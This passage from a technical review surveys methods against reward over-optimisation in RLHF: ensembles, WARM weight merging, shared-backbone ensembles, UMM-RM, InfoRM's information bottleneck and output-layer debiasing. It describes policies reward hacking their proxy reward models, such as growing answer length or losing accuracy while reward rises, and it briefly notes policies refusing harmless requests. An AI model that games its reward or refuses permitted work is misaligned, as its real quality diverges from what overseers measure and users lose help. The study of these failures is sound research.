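| Reward models | v | Limit on overrating | Limit on lost quality |
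|---|---|---|---|
| One | s² | 2.9 s | 5.8 s |
| Five, independent | 0.2 s² | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Five, r = 0.6 | 0.68 s² | 2.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Fifty, r = 0.6 | 0.608 s² | 2.2 s | 4.5 s |

With r = 0.6, a five-member ensemble choosing among 64 answers has the same limit as a single reward model choosing among 17.

These are worst-case limits, and the second is very loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. The guarantee also fits best-of-n much better than PPO. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has found so far. A policy in training violates this condition because it moves towards answers that the reward models overrate.

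### When averaging helped in practice

Afrin and Shihab tested real ensembles with five public reward models, three built on DeBERTa (a small language model) and one each on Gemma and Mistral. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, whose answers a program can check. They tried every combination of the five reward models and kept 120 problems for the final comparison.

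The ensemble of all five reward models chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also overrated its chosen solutions less, and this effect was much clearer. No other aggregation rule differed detectably from the plain mean in the number of correct choices. The mean chose a correct solution for 12 of the 120 problems, and the minimum for 13. Only 3% of the candidate solutions were correct, so the test could detect only large differences between rules.

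An earlier comparison by the same researchers had a similar result. Using four reward models instead of one reduced the overrating of the top-scored answer out of 32 by 33% for one policy and 46% for another, but reduced the lost quality by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble's scores can therefore become more realistic without the answers it selects improving as much.

The four models, from three families, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model. Any error in this reference model shifts all the measured errors together, so it looks like an error the members share. Using two independent reference models would remove the problem in theory, but good ones are hard to find. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K solutions and −0.21 on answers to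 open-ended prompts.

They also cite a 2026 study by Kohli, who found that nine leading language models from seven families provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes when used as judges.

### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation, both under best-of-n and under PPO with a small KL penalty. They found this even though they used only fine-tuning ensembles, which were the weaker kind in the Google experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. They also searched harder, sampling up to 12,500 answers per prompt compared with at most 64 in the Google experiments.

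The source of the labels is a more plausible explanation. In the simulation, one gold model both labelled the training pairs and scored the final policy. If the gold model scores long answers higher, a proxy that learns to do the same is correct by definition, and the bias never shows up as over-optimisation. With human labels, the same bias can count as an error when another judge compares the answers or a researcher reads the policy's answers.

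The simulated label noise also suits ensembles, because randomly flipped labels contain no consistent pattern for all the members to learn, whereas a preference that human labellers share creates one.

The two studies also measured optimisation differently. Coste and colleagues followed the gold score during a single training run, usually of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL penalty, roughly until it stopped improving, because a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at its distance from the SFT model.

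The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. In both, ensembles beat single reward models, but over-optimisation could return when the KL penalty was too weak. No experiment has varied the differences between the studies one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. But the reward hacks that survived ensembling came from human-labelled data or from a reward that measured only part of what people want, and the simulation contained neither.

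### Making the members less alike

Pretraining each reward model separately makes an ensemble more diverse, but it is very expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models so that others could build such ensembles, though the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to create diversity during fine-tuning. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrix W and learns a small correction, the product BA of two narrow matrices. This lets five members share one large model and differ only in their corrections.

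Because such members tend to be very similar, the training loss includes a term that rewards differences between their A matrices. The term uses the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the five matrices stacked together, which is high when the rows point in many different directions. The norm is divided by the overall size of the entries so that training can't raise it just by making the weights larger. For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and about 1.41 if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

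Diversifying the ensemble improved accuracy only slightly. With Llama-2-7B on human-labelled conversations, a single fully fine-tuned reward model ranked 68.5% of pairs correctly, an ordinary LoRA ensemble 71.0% and the diversified ensemble 72.0%. With a model of about 330 million parameters, trained on Reddit summaries, the extra term made no difference to accuracy. Diversification did make disagreement between members more informative during PPO. In the ordinary ensemble, disagreement rose early and then could not be used to tell good answers from over-optimised ones. In the diversified ensemble, it kept rising as the policy moved away from the SFT model.

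Diversity alone did not prevent over-optimisation. When Zhai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on the diversified ensemble's mean score, the gold score still fell significantly. It stopped falling once they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores from the mean. But that experiment, like Coste and colleagues', used labels from the gold model, so it provides little evidence about biases that human labels would give to every member. Different A matrices also don't guarantee different errors, since two members can compute the same preference for length in different ways.

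Another option is to combine reward models built on different language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that such models differ systematically. They had reward models score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across ten leading reward models, those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama to words about individual achievement, such as "success". The language models already showed the same pattern before any reward training.

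Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. They needed about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce it substantially, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two families. Five reward models built on Llama would therefore probably share Llama's leaning and disagree little about it. Adding Gemma models would expose the difference, but the ensemble's average would depend on how many of each the developer included. These tests used mostly one-word answers, so the size of the effect on full-length answers is less certain.

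Mixing model families has not reliably prevented reward hacking either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B policy trained to solve GSM8K problems without the correct answers. Its reward was the average log-probability that four language models, the Qwen model itself and one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave to "Yes" when they evaluated a solution. The policy's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average reward kept increasing. The evaluators were general language models rather than trained reward models. The experiment also used only the mean of their scores, and a more cautious way of combining them might have delayed the decline.

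## Merging several reward models into one

An ensemble of k reward models needs k times the memory and computation of a single one. At two bytes per parameter, one 7-billion-parameter reward model takes up about 14 gigabytes, and five take up 70. PPO also has to hold the policy and the SFT model in memory, and every member of the ensemble must score every answer the policy writes. Researchers have reduced the memory and computation needed by merging the members into one model or by sharing most of the weights between them.

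### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the reward models' weights instead of their scores. (The name stands for "weight averaged reward models".) The procedure has three steps:

1. Attach a scoring layer to the SFT model and train only that layer, so that every reward model starts with the same one.
2. Fine-tune the whole model several times on the same preference pairs, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random).
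3. Set each weight of the merged model to the mean of the corresponding weights in the fine-tuned models.

Some runs start from earlier checkpoints of the SFT model to make the reward models less alike. The merged model is as small and fast as a single reward model, but a developer still has to complete all the training runs. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute to train but improved accuracy less.

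Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces one that works far worse than either. For example, a tiny reward model might have two internal units, one that detects accuracy and raises the score and one that detects rudeness and lowers it. A second model with the same units in the opposite order gives exactly the same scores. If the two models' weights are averaged, each unit responds half to accuracy and half to rudeness, and the positive and negative weights in the scoring layer cancel, so the merged model scores every answer zero.

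Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model avoids this problem because it moves the weights only a little, so each unit roughly keeps its role. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that blending the weights of two such reward models produced a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Earlier work had found that it fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

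### Where it differs from averaging scores

If the models are close together, averaging weights and averaging scores give nearly the same result. Write each model's weights as the average φ plus a small deviation δᵢ. Then, to first order,

score of model i ≈ r(φ) + δᵢ · (gradient of r at φ)

The deviations sum to zero, so the mean of the scores equals the merged model's score, r(φ), apart from any difference due to squares and products of the deviations.

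A reward model with two weights shows both the agreement and the difference. Let the score be f × w, where f is how strongly the model detects some feature and w is how much the scoring layer counts it:

| | Model 1 (f, w) | Model 2 (f, w) | Mean of scores | Score from mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models learn the feature | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.2, 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.045 |
| Only model 1 learns it | 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

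Ramé and colleagues generalise the bottom row to a feature learned by any share p of the training runs. Averaging the reward models' scores multiplies the feature's contribution by p, while averaging their weights multiplies it by p². A feature that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its contribution in an ensemble but only 4% in the merged model. A feature that every run learns keeps its full contribution in both. The derivation assumes a simplified two-layer model in which a run either learns a feature completely or misses it.

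The formula could help with label noise. To fit a wrong label, a reward model has to memorise some quirk of that example, and different runs tend to memorise different quirks. But the formula also suppresses a useful feature that only one run learns.

### The label-noise experiment

Ramé and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, using small reward models from Google's PaLM family. A much larger PaLM model supplied the preference labels instead of people. They swapped 25% of the training labels, trained reward models on the data in different orders, and compared averaging the models' weights with averaging their scores.

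The merged model agreed with the swapped labels less often than the ensemble did, so it had memorised fewer of them. It was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training pairs, about as accurate or better on held-out pairs, and more accurate on summaries written by other policies.

Merging raised accuracy on new summaries by only two percentage points at most across the pairs of reward models tested, and lowered agreement with the swapped labels by up to about six points. Much of the memorisation remained. In the paper's main example, the reward models and their blends agreed with 45% to 49% of the swapped labels. They ranked about 77% of held-out pairs correctly, so a model that had learned nothing from the wrong labels should have agreed with only about 23% of them.

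### Training policies with WARM

For the reinforcement learning experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models on the original labels and ranked them by accuracy on summaries from other policies. They merged the best two, the best six or all ten. For comparison, they averaged the scores of the best two, since a larger ensemble would have needed too much compute. They trained another small PaLM model as the policy, using a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. They used a larger "control" reward model to track quality during training.

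The control score rose and then collapsed, as in other over-optimisation experiments. Merging more reward models raised the score and delayed the collapse, but going from six to ten only delayed it further without raising the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four models were too inaccurate to raise it.

The large PaLM model also compared the policies' summaries directly. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with six merged reward models beat the SFT model 99.8% of the time. It won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. The same PaLM model had also labelled the training data, a weakness these win rates share with Coste and colleagues' simulation.

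Surprisingly, merging two reward models gave a clearly higher control score than averaging their scores. The two methods differed little in accuracy on the original labels, so accuracy can't easily explain the gap. Ramé and colleagues argue that a merged model's score changes less when an answer changes slightly, which would make reinforcement learning more stable. If so, merging would also reduce the inconsistency that rewording tests measure, but they did not run such a test.

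The best KL penalty was also lower with WARM than with a single reward model, so the policy could move further from the SFT model before its quality fell.

### The price of a shared starting point

Merging works only for reward models with the same pretraining, so WARM can't merge a Llama reward model with a Gemma one. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models with the same pretraining shared the most errors.

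Merging also leaves only one score, so a developer can't use disagreement between members by taking their minimum score or subtracting the variance. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that if every reward model relies on length, the merged one probably will too. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) confirmed that merging can leave a shared bias in place, finding that WARM did not stop PPO from amplifying a bias that the preference data already favoured.

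### Ensembles that share a backbone

An ensemble can keep several scores with less computation if its members share a backbone, meaning all of the language model below the scoring layer. In the simplest version, each member has only its own scoring layer, or head. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared this version with full ensembles and with LoRA ensembles, in which each member also has a small correction to the backbone's weights.

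The methods save different things:

| Method | Memory for scoring | Passes through a backbone per answer | Shows disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | k models | k | Yes |
| WARM | 1 model | 1 | No |
| Separate heads | 1 model and k heads | 1 | Yes |
| LoRA ensemble | 1 model, k heads and k corrections | k | Yes |

A head for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has about 4,000 weights, so extra heads add almost no memory or computation. LoRA corrections are also small, often under 1% of the model's size, so using them saves memory. But they save little scoring time, because each correction changes the backbone's internal vectors and the model has to process an answer once for every ensemble member.

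Separate heads have a mathematical limitation. If the backbone turns an answer into a vector v and head i computes wᵢ · v, the mean score is

(w₁ · v + … + wₖ · v) / k = [(w₁ + … + wₖ) / k] · v

When the reward models in an ensemble are linear heads on a shared backbone, the mean of their scores equals the score of a single head with averaged weights. After training, the averaged ensemble is therefore equivalent to an ordinary reward model, and any advantage must come from how the heads affect the backbone during training. Rules based on the minimum or variance still use the heads' separate scores, but every head depends on the same features.

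Even so, separate heads did well in one direct comparison. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and scored it with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy reached a similar gold score with three heads on one backbone as with three full reward models. The heads needed one pass over the training data, while each full model took three.

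Zhang and colleagues found a small advantage for LoRA ensembles. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, averaged the scores of three members per ensemble, and had GPT-4 judge the answers against those of a GPT-3 baseline. All the ensembles beat a single reward model. LoRA and full ensembles did best with best-of-n, and LoRA ensembles did best with PPO. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean worked about as well as using the mean alone.

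On MT-Bench, the policy trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 out of 10 and the one trained with separate heads scored 4.20, but their error ranges overlap. The two ensembles were also trained differently. LoRA alone performed poorly, so the researchers first trained the whole backbone with several heads on one dataset, then trained the LoRA corrections on human preferences. Some of the LoRA ensemble's advantage may come from finishing on the human data. The paper also gives a score of 4.16 for the full ensemble, but the origin of that figure is unclear because the paper reports that three full models were too large to run with PPO.

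### Expanding one model and merging it back

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026; first released in December 2025) creates the diversity inside a single model. It uses a mixture of experts, in which a layer has several alternative versions (the experts) and a small router selects which to use for each token, or piece of text.

The method copies each of the SFT model's feed-forward layers, which process tokens one at a time, into eight identical experts. One shared expert is always active and supplies 75% of the layer's output. A router picks two, four or six of the other seven, which supply the remaining 25%. The experts diverge as they are trained on preference pairs.

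The experts' weights are then averaged to give an ordinary layer again:

merged weights = 0.75 × shared expert + g₁ × expert 1 + … + g₇ × expert 7

The seven values of g sum to 0.25 and start out equal. Calibration on 1,000 preference pairs then adjusts them, but probably very little, because it lasts at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If it uses the Adam optimiser, like the rest of the training, the largest g can end up only about 4% above the smallest. As in WARM, the experts can be averaged because they all began as copies of the same weights.

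Fu and Xue tested the method on models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their gold model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on the same preference data. With a single 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's gold score rose early in PPO and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, the score rose higher and also declined, but it finished well above the score with the single model. UMM-RM with four or six active experts generally scored higher than both WARM and ensembles of four reward models. However, this was a fairly weak version of WARM. It merged three models trained at different learning rates, whereas Ramé and colleagues got their best results with six.

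GPT-4.1 nano also compared the policies' answers. These are the results for UMM-RM with six active experts:

| Opponent | UMM-RM wins | Ties | UMM-RM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| SFT model | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

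UMM-RM's advantage over the mean is small, and with four active experts it lost to the mean, 11.8% to 17.1%. Fu and Xue do not compare it with WARM in this way.

Some of the single reward models also performed poorly. One with 0.5 billion parameters ranked only 38.6% of harmlessness pairs correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. UMM-RM raised this by 12.2 points to 50.8%, which is still no better than chance.

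The savings in scoring time are clearer. UMM-RM scored a batch of 32 answers in 382 milliseconds, the same as a single reward model, while the four-model ensemble took 1,544. UMM-RM took about two hours to train, compared with one for a single model and four for the ensemble.

The results depend heavily on the shared expert's weight. At 0.1, the policy's proxy score kept climbing late in training while its gold score fell. At 0.9, the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings tested. The usual setting of 0.75 gave the highest peak gold score, but 0.5 gave the highest gold score at the end of training.

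The unmerged mixture of experts takes 2.4 times as long as the merged model to score an answer, but merging may also reduce protection against over-optimisation. With four active experts, the merged model reached higher gold scores sooner and then held fairly steady. With six, it reached a higher peak and then declined, while the gold score from the unmerged model generally kept rising until training ended.

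## InfoRM and the information bottleneck (2024)

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the training of a single reward model, whereas ensembles and merged models combine several. The reward model compresses each answer into a short, noisy vector before computing a score. Training penalises the information this vector keeps about the answer, so a feature is worth keeping only if it helps predict people's choices. This training objective is called an information bottleneck.

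The stated reason for the bottleneck changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the first version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues attributed over-optimisation to poor generalisation and inconsistent preference data. The paper gave typical annotator agreement as only 60% to 70%. The final abstract attributes over-optimisation to reliance on spurious features and no longer mentions inconsistent data.

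The difference matters because a bottleneck should handle random labelling errors better than spurious features such as length. Random errors follow no pattern, so what a reward model learns from them doesn't help it predict other labels, but a spurious feature often does.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a latent vector S and a preference label Y, it is

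I(S;Y) = average of log [p(s, y) / (p(s) · p(y))]

If S and Y are unrelated, the ratio is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

Suppose the label is equally likely to favour the first or the second answer, so that learning it provides one bit. A feature that points to one of the two answers then carries this much information about the label:

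| Labels that agree with the feature | Information about the label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

InfoRM's objective is to maximise

I(S;Y) − β · I(X;S|Y)

Here X is the prompt with its two answers, and S contains a latent vector for each answer. The second term is the information S provides about X once the label is known, such as the topic of the prompt. The constant β sets how strongly that information is penalized, and is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves.

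### From the objective to a loss

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real text. Miao and colleagues therefore train on a lower bound, which they derive as follows:

1. **Simplify the penalty.** The reward model computes S from X alone, so I(X;S) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S|Y). Replacing I(X;S|Y) with I(X;S), which is at least as large, gives a lower bound on the objective.
2. **Add noise.** For each answer, the language model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation τ for every dimension of the latent vector. The vector is s = μ + τε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Because the noise enters separately, training can adjust μ and τ in the usual way.
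3. **Predict the label.** A small network g turns each latent vector into a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability. The average log-probability of the actual labels, plus a constant, is at most I(S;Y). Lowering the ranking loss therefore raises a lower bound on I(S;Y).
4. **Limit the information.** I(X;S) is the average KL divergence between the distribution of s for one input and its distribution over all inputs. The second distribution is unknown, but putting any fixed distribution in its place can only increase the average. Miao and colleagues use a standard normal distribution.

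The result is a loss that a computer can evaluate for each preference pair:

loss = −log σ(g(s_preferred) − g(s_rejected)) + β · (KL_preferred + KL_rejected)

Each KL term is a sum over the dimensions of the latent vector, and one dimension contributes

½ · (μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and τ = 1 is pure noise, so its KL term is zero. With μ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the KL term is ½ · (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 0.82 nats, which adds 0.08 to the loss at β = 0.1.

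The KL penalty limits how much information the vector can hold. A reward model that ignored its input would have a ranking loss of 0.69 and no KL penalty. A model that minimizes the total loss must do at least as well, so at β = 0.1 its KL term can average at most 6.9 nats per pair, or about 3.5 nats per answer. That is enough for roughly four dimensions like the one in the example, but the best version of InfoRM had 128, so most of its dimensions should carry very little information.

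InfoRM adds about a million weights to a 7-billion-parameter reward model and scores an answer in one pass, so it takes far less compute to run than an ensemble.

### The simulation

Miao and colleagues first used a simulation much like that of Coste and colleagues. The policy and the proxy reward models came from the Pythia family of open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 20,000 prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data.

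With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score fell late in PPO while the proxy score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout training, with or without label noise. InfoRM also improved as the proxy grew, and it beat larger standard proxies.

A KL penalty helped the ordinary proxy only up to a coefficient of about 0.001. Stronger penalties lowered its final gold score. InfoRM did better than the ordinary proxy at every penalty strength tested.

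The researchers also ran PPO on prompts from Flan, which differs from the proxies' training data. In the first version of the paper, the final gold score was about 7% lower on these prompts for InfoRM and 20% to 25% lower for the baselines.

This is good evidence that the bottleneck helps with random label noise. Like Coste and colleagues' simulation, it provides little evidence on whether the method helps with spurious features, because the gold model both labelled the training pairs and scored the policy.

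### The 7-billion-parameter experiments

The main experiments used human preference labels. For conversations, Miao and colleagues built the policy and the reward models on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot. The training data were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. A separate experiment used Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time.

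The table gives InfoRM's wins and losses against each opponent as percentages. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 57.0–16.0 | 57.1–16.6 | 48.9–20.2 | 73.1–9.5 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5–12.0 | 54.2–13.3 | 45.1–23.5 | 70.4–11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0–19.5 | 44.3–11.4 | 38.5–26.3 | 68.6–9.8 |
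| Ensemble, variance rule | 43.1–23.8 | 49.3–15.9 | 37.3–24.9 | 61.4–10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1–25.5 | 49.3–12.2 | 30.3–29.2 | 63.1–18.3 |

InfoRM won every comparison, but it barely beat WARM on AlpacaFarm, the only test set whose prompts came from a different source than the training data. Its lead over every opponent was smallest there, which fits poorly with its main promise of better generalisation.

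Combining InfoRM with ensembles or WARM helped further. An ensemble with a bottleneck in each member beat an ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6% on Anthropic-Helpful. WARM with a bottleneck beat ordinary WARM by 37.9% to 21.1% on AlpacaFarm and by 67.9% to 7.9% on Anthropic-Harmless. On all four test sets, each combination beat its ordinary counterpart by a wider margin than InfoRM alone did. The bottleneck therefore seems to correct some errors that averaging does not.

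The size of InfoRM's advantage depends on how well the researchers tuned the baselines. On Anthropic-Helpful, WARM lost to InfoRM by 54.2% to 21.7% at a learning rate of 1e-7, but by only 41.1% to 25.5% at its best learning rate. The main results use the best setting tried for each baseline. In the first version of the paper, InfoRM beat the standard reward model by 66.7% to 11.1% on AlpacaFarm, a far wider margin than in the final version.

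The results also have no error bars. In the checklist published with the NeurIPS version, Miao and colleagues say they used the same random seed for all experiments because repeating them would have taken too much computing power. Reward models trained with different seeds can lead to noticeably different policies, so a single run is weak evidence for the smaller differences.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), reports consistent improvements over standard reward models on a wider range of language models.

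### Accuracy and settings

InfoRM hardly changed accuracy on familiar data. It ranked 73.7% of Anthropic-Helpful pairs correctly, compared with 73.6% for the standard reward model, and 72.7% of Anthropic-Harmless pairs, compared with 72.3%. Its lead over the standard model was larger on less familiar data, at 66.6% to 65.4% on AlpacaEval and 46.9% to 40.6% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions.

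Miao and colleagues tried latent vectors of 32, 64 and 128 dimensions and β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The best policy on Anthropic-Harmless came from 128 dimensions and β = 0.1. These were the highest values tried, so higher ones might work better.

The first version of the paper presented fewer dimensions as protection against inconsistent labels, but the largest number worked best. The success of the highest β, however, supports compression, because a higher β penalizes information more heavily.

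### Why length can survive the bottleneck

The objective penalises information that doesn't help predict the label, but length often helps predict it. If labellers prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, knowing which answer is longer provides about 0.03 bits of information about the label.

Recording which answer is longer takes one bit, which adds a penalty of 0.1 bits at β = 0.1. That is more than the feature's benefit, so ideal compression would drop it. At β = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.01 bits, so ideal compression would keep the feature.

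A blurred record of the feature is cheaper but also less informative. If the feature agrees with a share a of the labels, each bit spent on recording it can provide at most (2a − 1)² bits about the label. For a = 0.6 this is 0.04, so the feature survives when β is below 0.04. Turned around, the formula gives the agreement a feature needs in order to survive:

| β | Minimum agreement with labels |
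|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 55% |
| 0.001 | 52% |

This calculation overstates the bottleneck's benefit because it treats length as the only feature. In practice, a reward model can store several features in one dimension. Suppose the best predictor of people's choices is 3 × accuracy + 1 × length, where accuracy and length vary independently and by the same amount. One dimension of the latent vector can hold the whole sum.

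The KL penalty on that dimension depends on how widely μ varies and how much noise there is, but not on what μ represents. A dimension that held only accuracy could have exactly the same penalty, but it would capture just 90% of the variation in the sum and would predict the labels less well. Removing length therefore doesn't improve the training objective at any β low enough for the dimension to be worth using. A higher β makes the combined signal noisier but doesn't reduce length's share of it.

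The bottleneck can remove features that don't help predict preferences, such as the topic of a prompt or a quirk that identifies a single mislabelled example. This is consistent with its good results under random label noise. But the objective cannot distinguish a feature that people value from one that only correlates with their choices.

Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem that bounds the reward model's expected error in terms of the information in S. The theorem covers new examples from the same distribution as the training data, but not the unfamiliar answers that a policy writes under heavy optimisation. If length predicts labels in the training data, it predicts them equally well in new examples from that distribution, so a reward model that relies on length can satisfy the bound.

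### What the length results show

Miao and colleagues' main evidence that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information is that policies trained with InfoRM wrote significantly shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model. They measured average answer length during training on 12 datasets.

This shows that InfoRM reduced the growth in length, but not how. The reward model may have stopped favouring length itself, or the policy may have exploited all the reward model's errors less, which also made answers shorter. To test this directly, one could pad answers with empty text and check whether their scores rise. The comparison also leaves out ensembles and WARM, which might shorten answers too.

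In the paper's examples, policies trained with a standard reward model sometimes refused harmless requests, and InfoRM also reduced this excessive caution. Like the earlier evidence, these examples show how the policy behaves, not which features the reward model uses.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that InfoRM cannot guarantee that a bias is removed, because its objective does not constrain the biased feature. Their method, DIR, adds such a constraint.

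### Removing a named bias with mutual information

DIR requires the developer to name the unwanted feature, such as length, format or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its objective is to maximise

I(prediction; prompt and answers) − λ · I(prediction; named feature)

As in InfoRM, the ranking loss handles the first term. For the second, Li and colleagues train a small network to predict the named feature, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's internal vectors for the two answers. They alternate this step with training the reward model to make the prediction harder.

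The penalty compares the network's average log-probability for the correct feature with its average for features taken from other pairs. Suppose the network is 90% sure which answer is longer, is right 90% of the time, and each answer is equally likely to be the longer one. The two averages are −0.33 and −1.20, so the penalty is about 0.88 nats. The true mutual information is 0.37 nats, which the penalty exceeds because it is an upper bound. If the network can only guess at random, the penalty is zero. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would strengthen the bias, but this is presumably a misprint.)

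Unlike a penalty on linear correlation, this one can also detect non-linear dependence. For example, a reward model might score medium-length answers higher than both short and long ones. Its scores could then depend heavily on length without correlating linearly with it.

Removing every trace of a feature makes a reward model less accurate when the feature correlates with quality. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 60% of pairs. A perfect reward model would choose the longer answer 60% of the time. A model whose choices are independent of length would choose it only 50% of the time, and so would get at least one pair in ten wrong. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up, and a developer has to judge how much of the preference for length is spurious.

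### Editing the output layer

Some methods from 2026 remove a bias from a finished reward model without retraining it. They change the last layer, which usually computes the score as a weighted sum, w · h, where h is the model's internal vector for an answer and w is a list of weights. If a direction in the space of h represents the bias, a developer can change w so that movement in that direction no longer affects the score.

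In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) find such directions from pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed. They keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed answer, and average the difference between the two answers' internal vectors. They then subtract α times the part of w that lies along this average direction. When there are several biases, they find a direction for each and treat the directions together.

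Here is an invented example with internal vectors of two numbers and w = (2, 1):

| | Internal vector | Original score | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.50 | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| Flawed answer | (0.6, 1.8) | 3.00 | 2.43 | 2.29 |

Setting α = 1 removes the direction completely, but only produces a tie. Reversing the preference requires α > 1, which makes the feature count against an answer. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each of eight reward models and got values from 1.1 to 2.5, so the best edit for every model penalised the feature.

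The RewardHackBench test has 1,203 pairs of sound and flawed answers, covering 13 kinds of flaw. Many pairs concern law and compliance, and two attorneys helped write the sound answers for these. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time. The flawed legal answers are about as long as the sound ones, so length cannot explain these errors.

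HARVE targeted the three or four kinds of legal flaw that each reward model handled worst. Averaged over the eight models' published results, accuracy on these flaws rose from 62% to 86%, although the paper's text gives a gain of 21.1 points. Accuracy on the other kinds changed much less.

The edits also changed scores on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 32% to 64% on conversations but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

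*One Bias After Another* (2026) removes the unwanted directions from the internal vector h instead of from w. For a reward model with a linear output layer, the two edits give the same scores, because w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h for any unit vector p. The methods differ mainly in how they find the direction. *One Bias After Another* trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on examples with and without the bias.

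*BiasReducer* (2026) finds the direction in which internal vectors vary together with a chosen attribute, then shifts w along it. A full shift would remove the linear correlation between the score and the attribute, but the method tunes the size of the shift separately for each attribute on existing data, favouring large changes in the scores while limiting the loss of accuracy. Linear edits like these can leave a non-linear preference in place, such as one for medium length.

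### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter Llama policies against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four policies at each setting.

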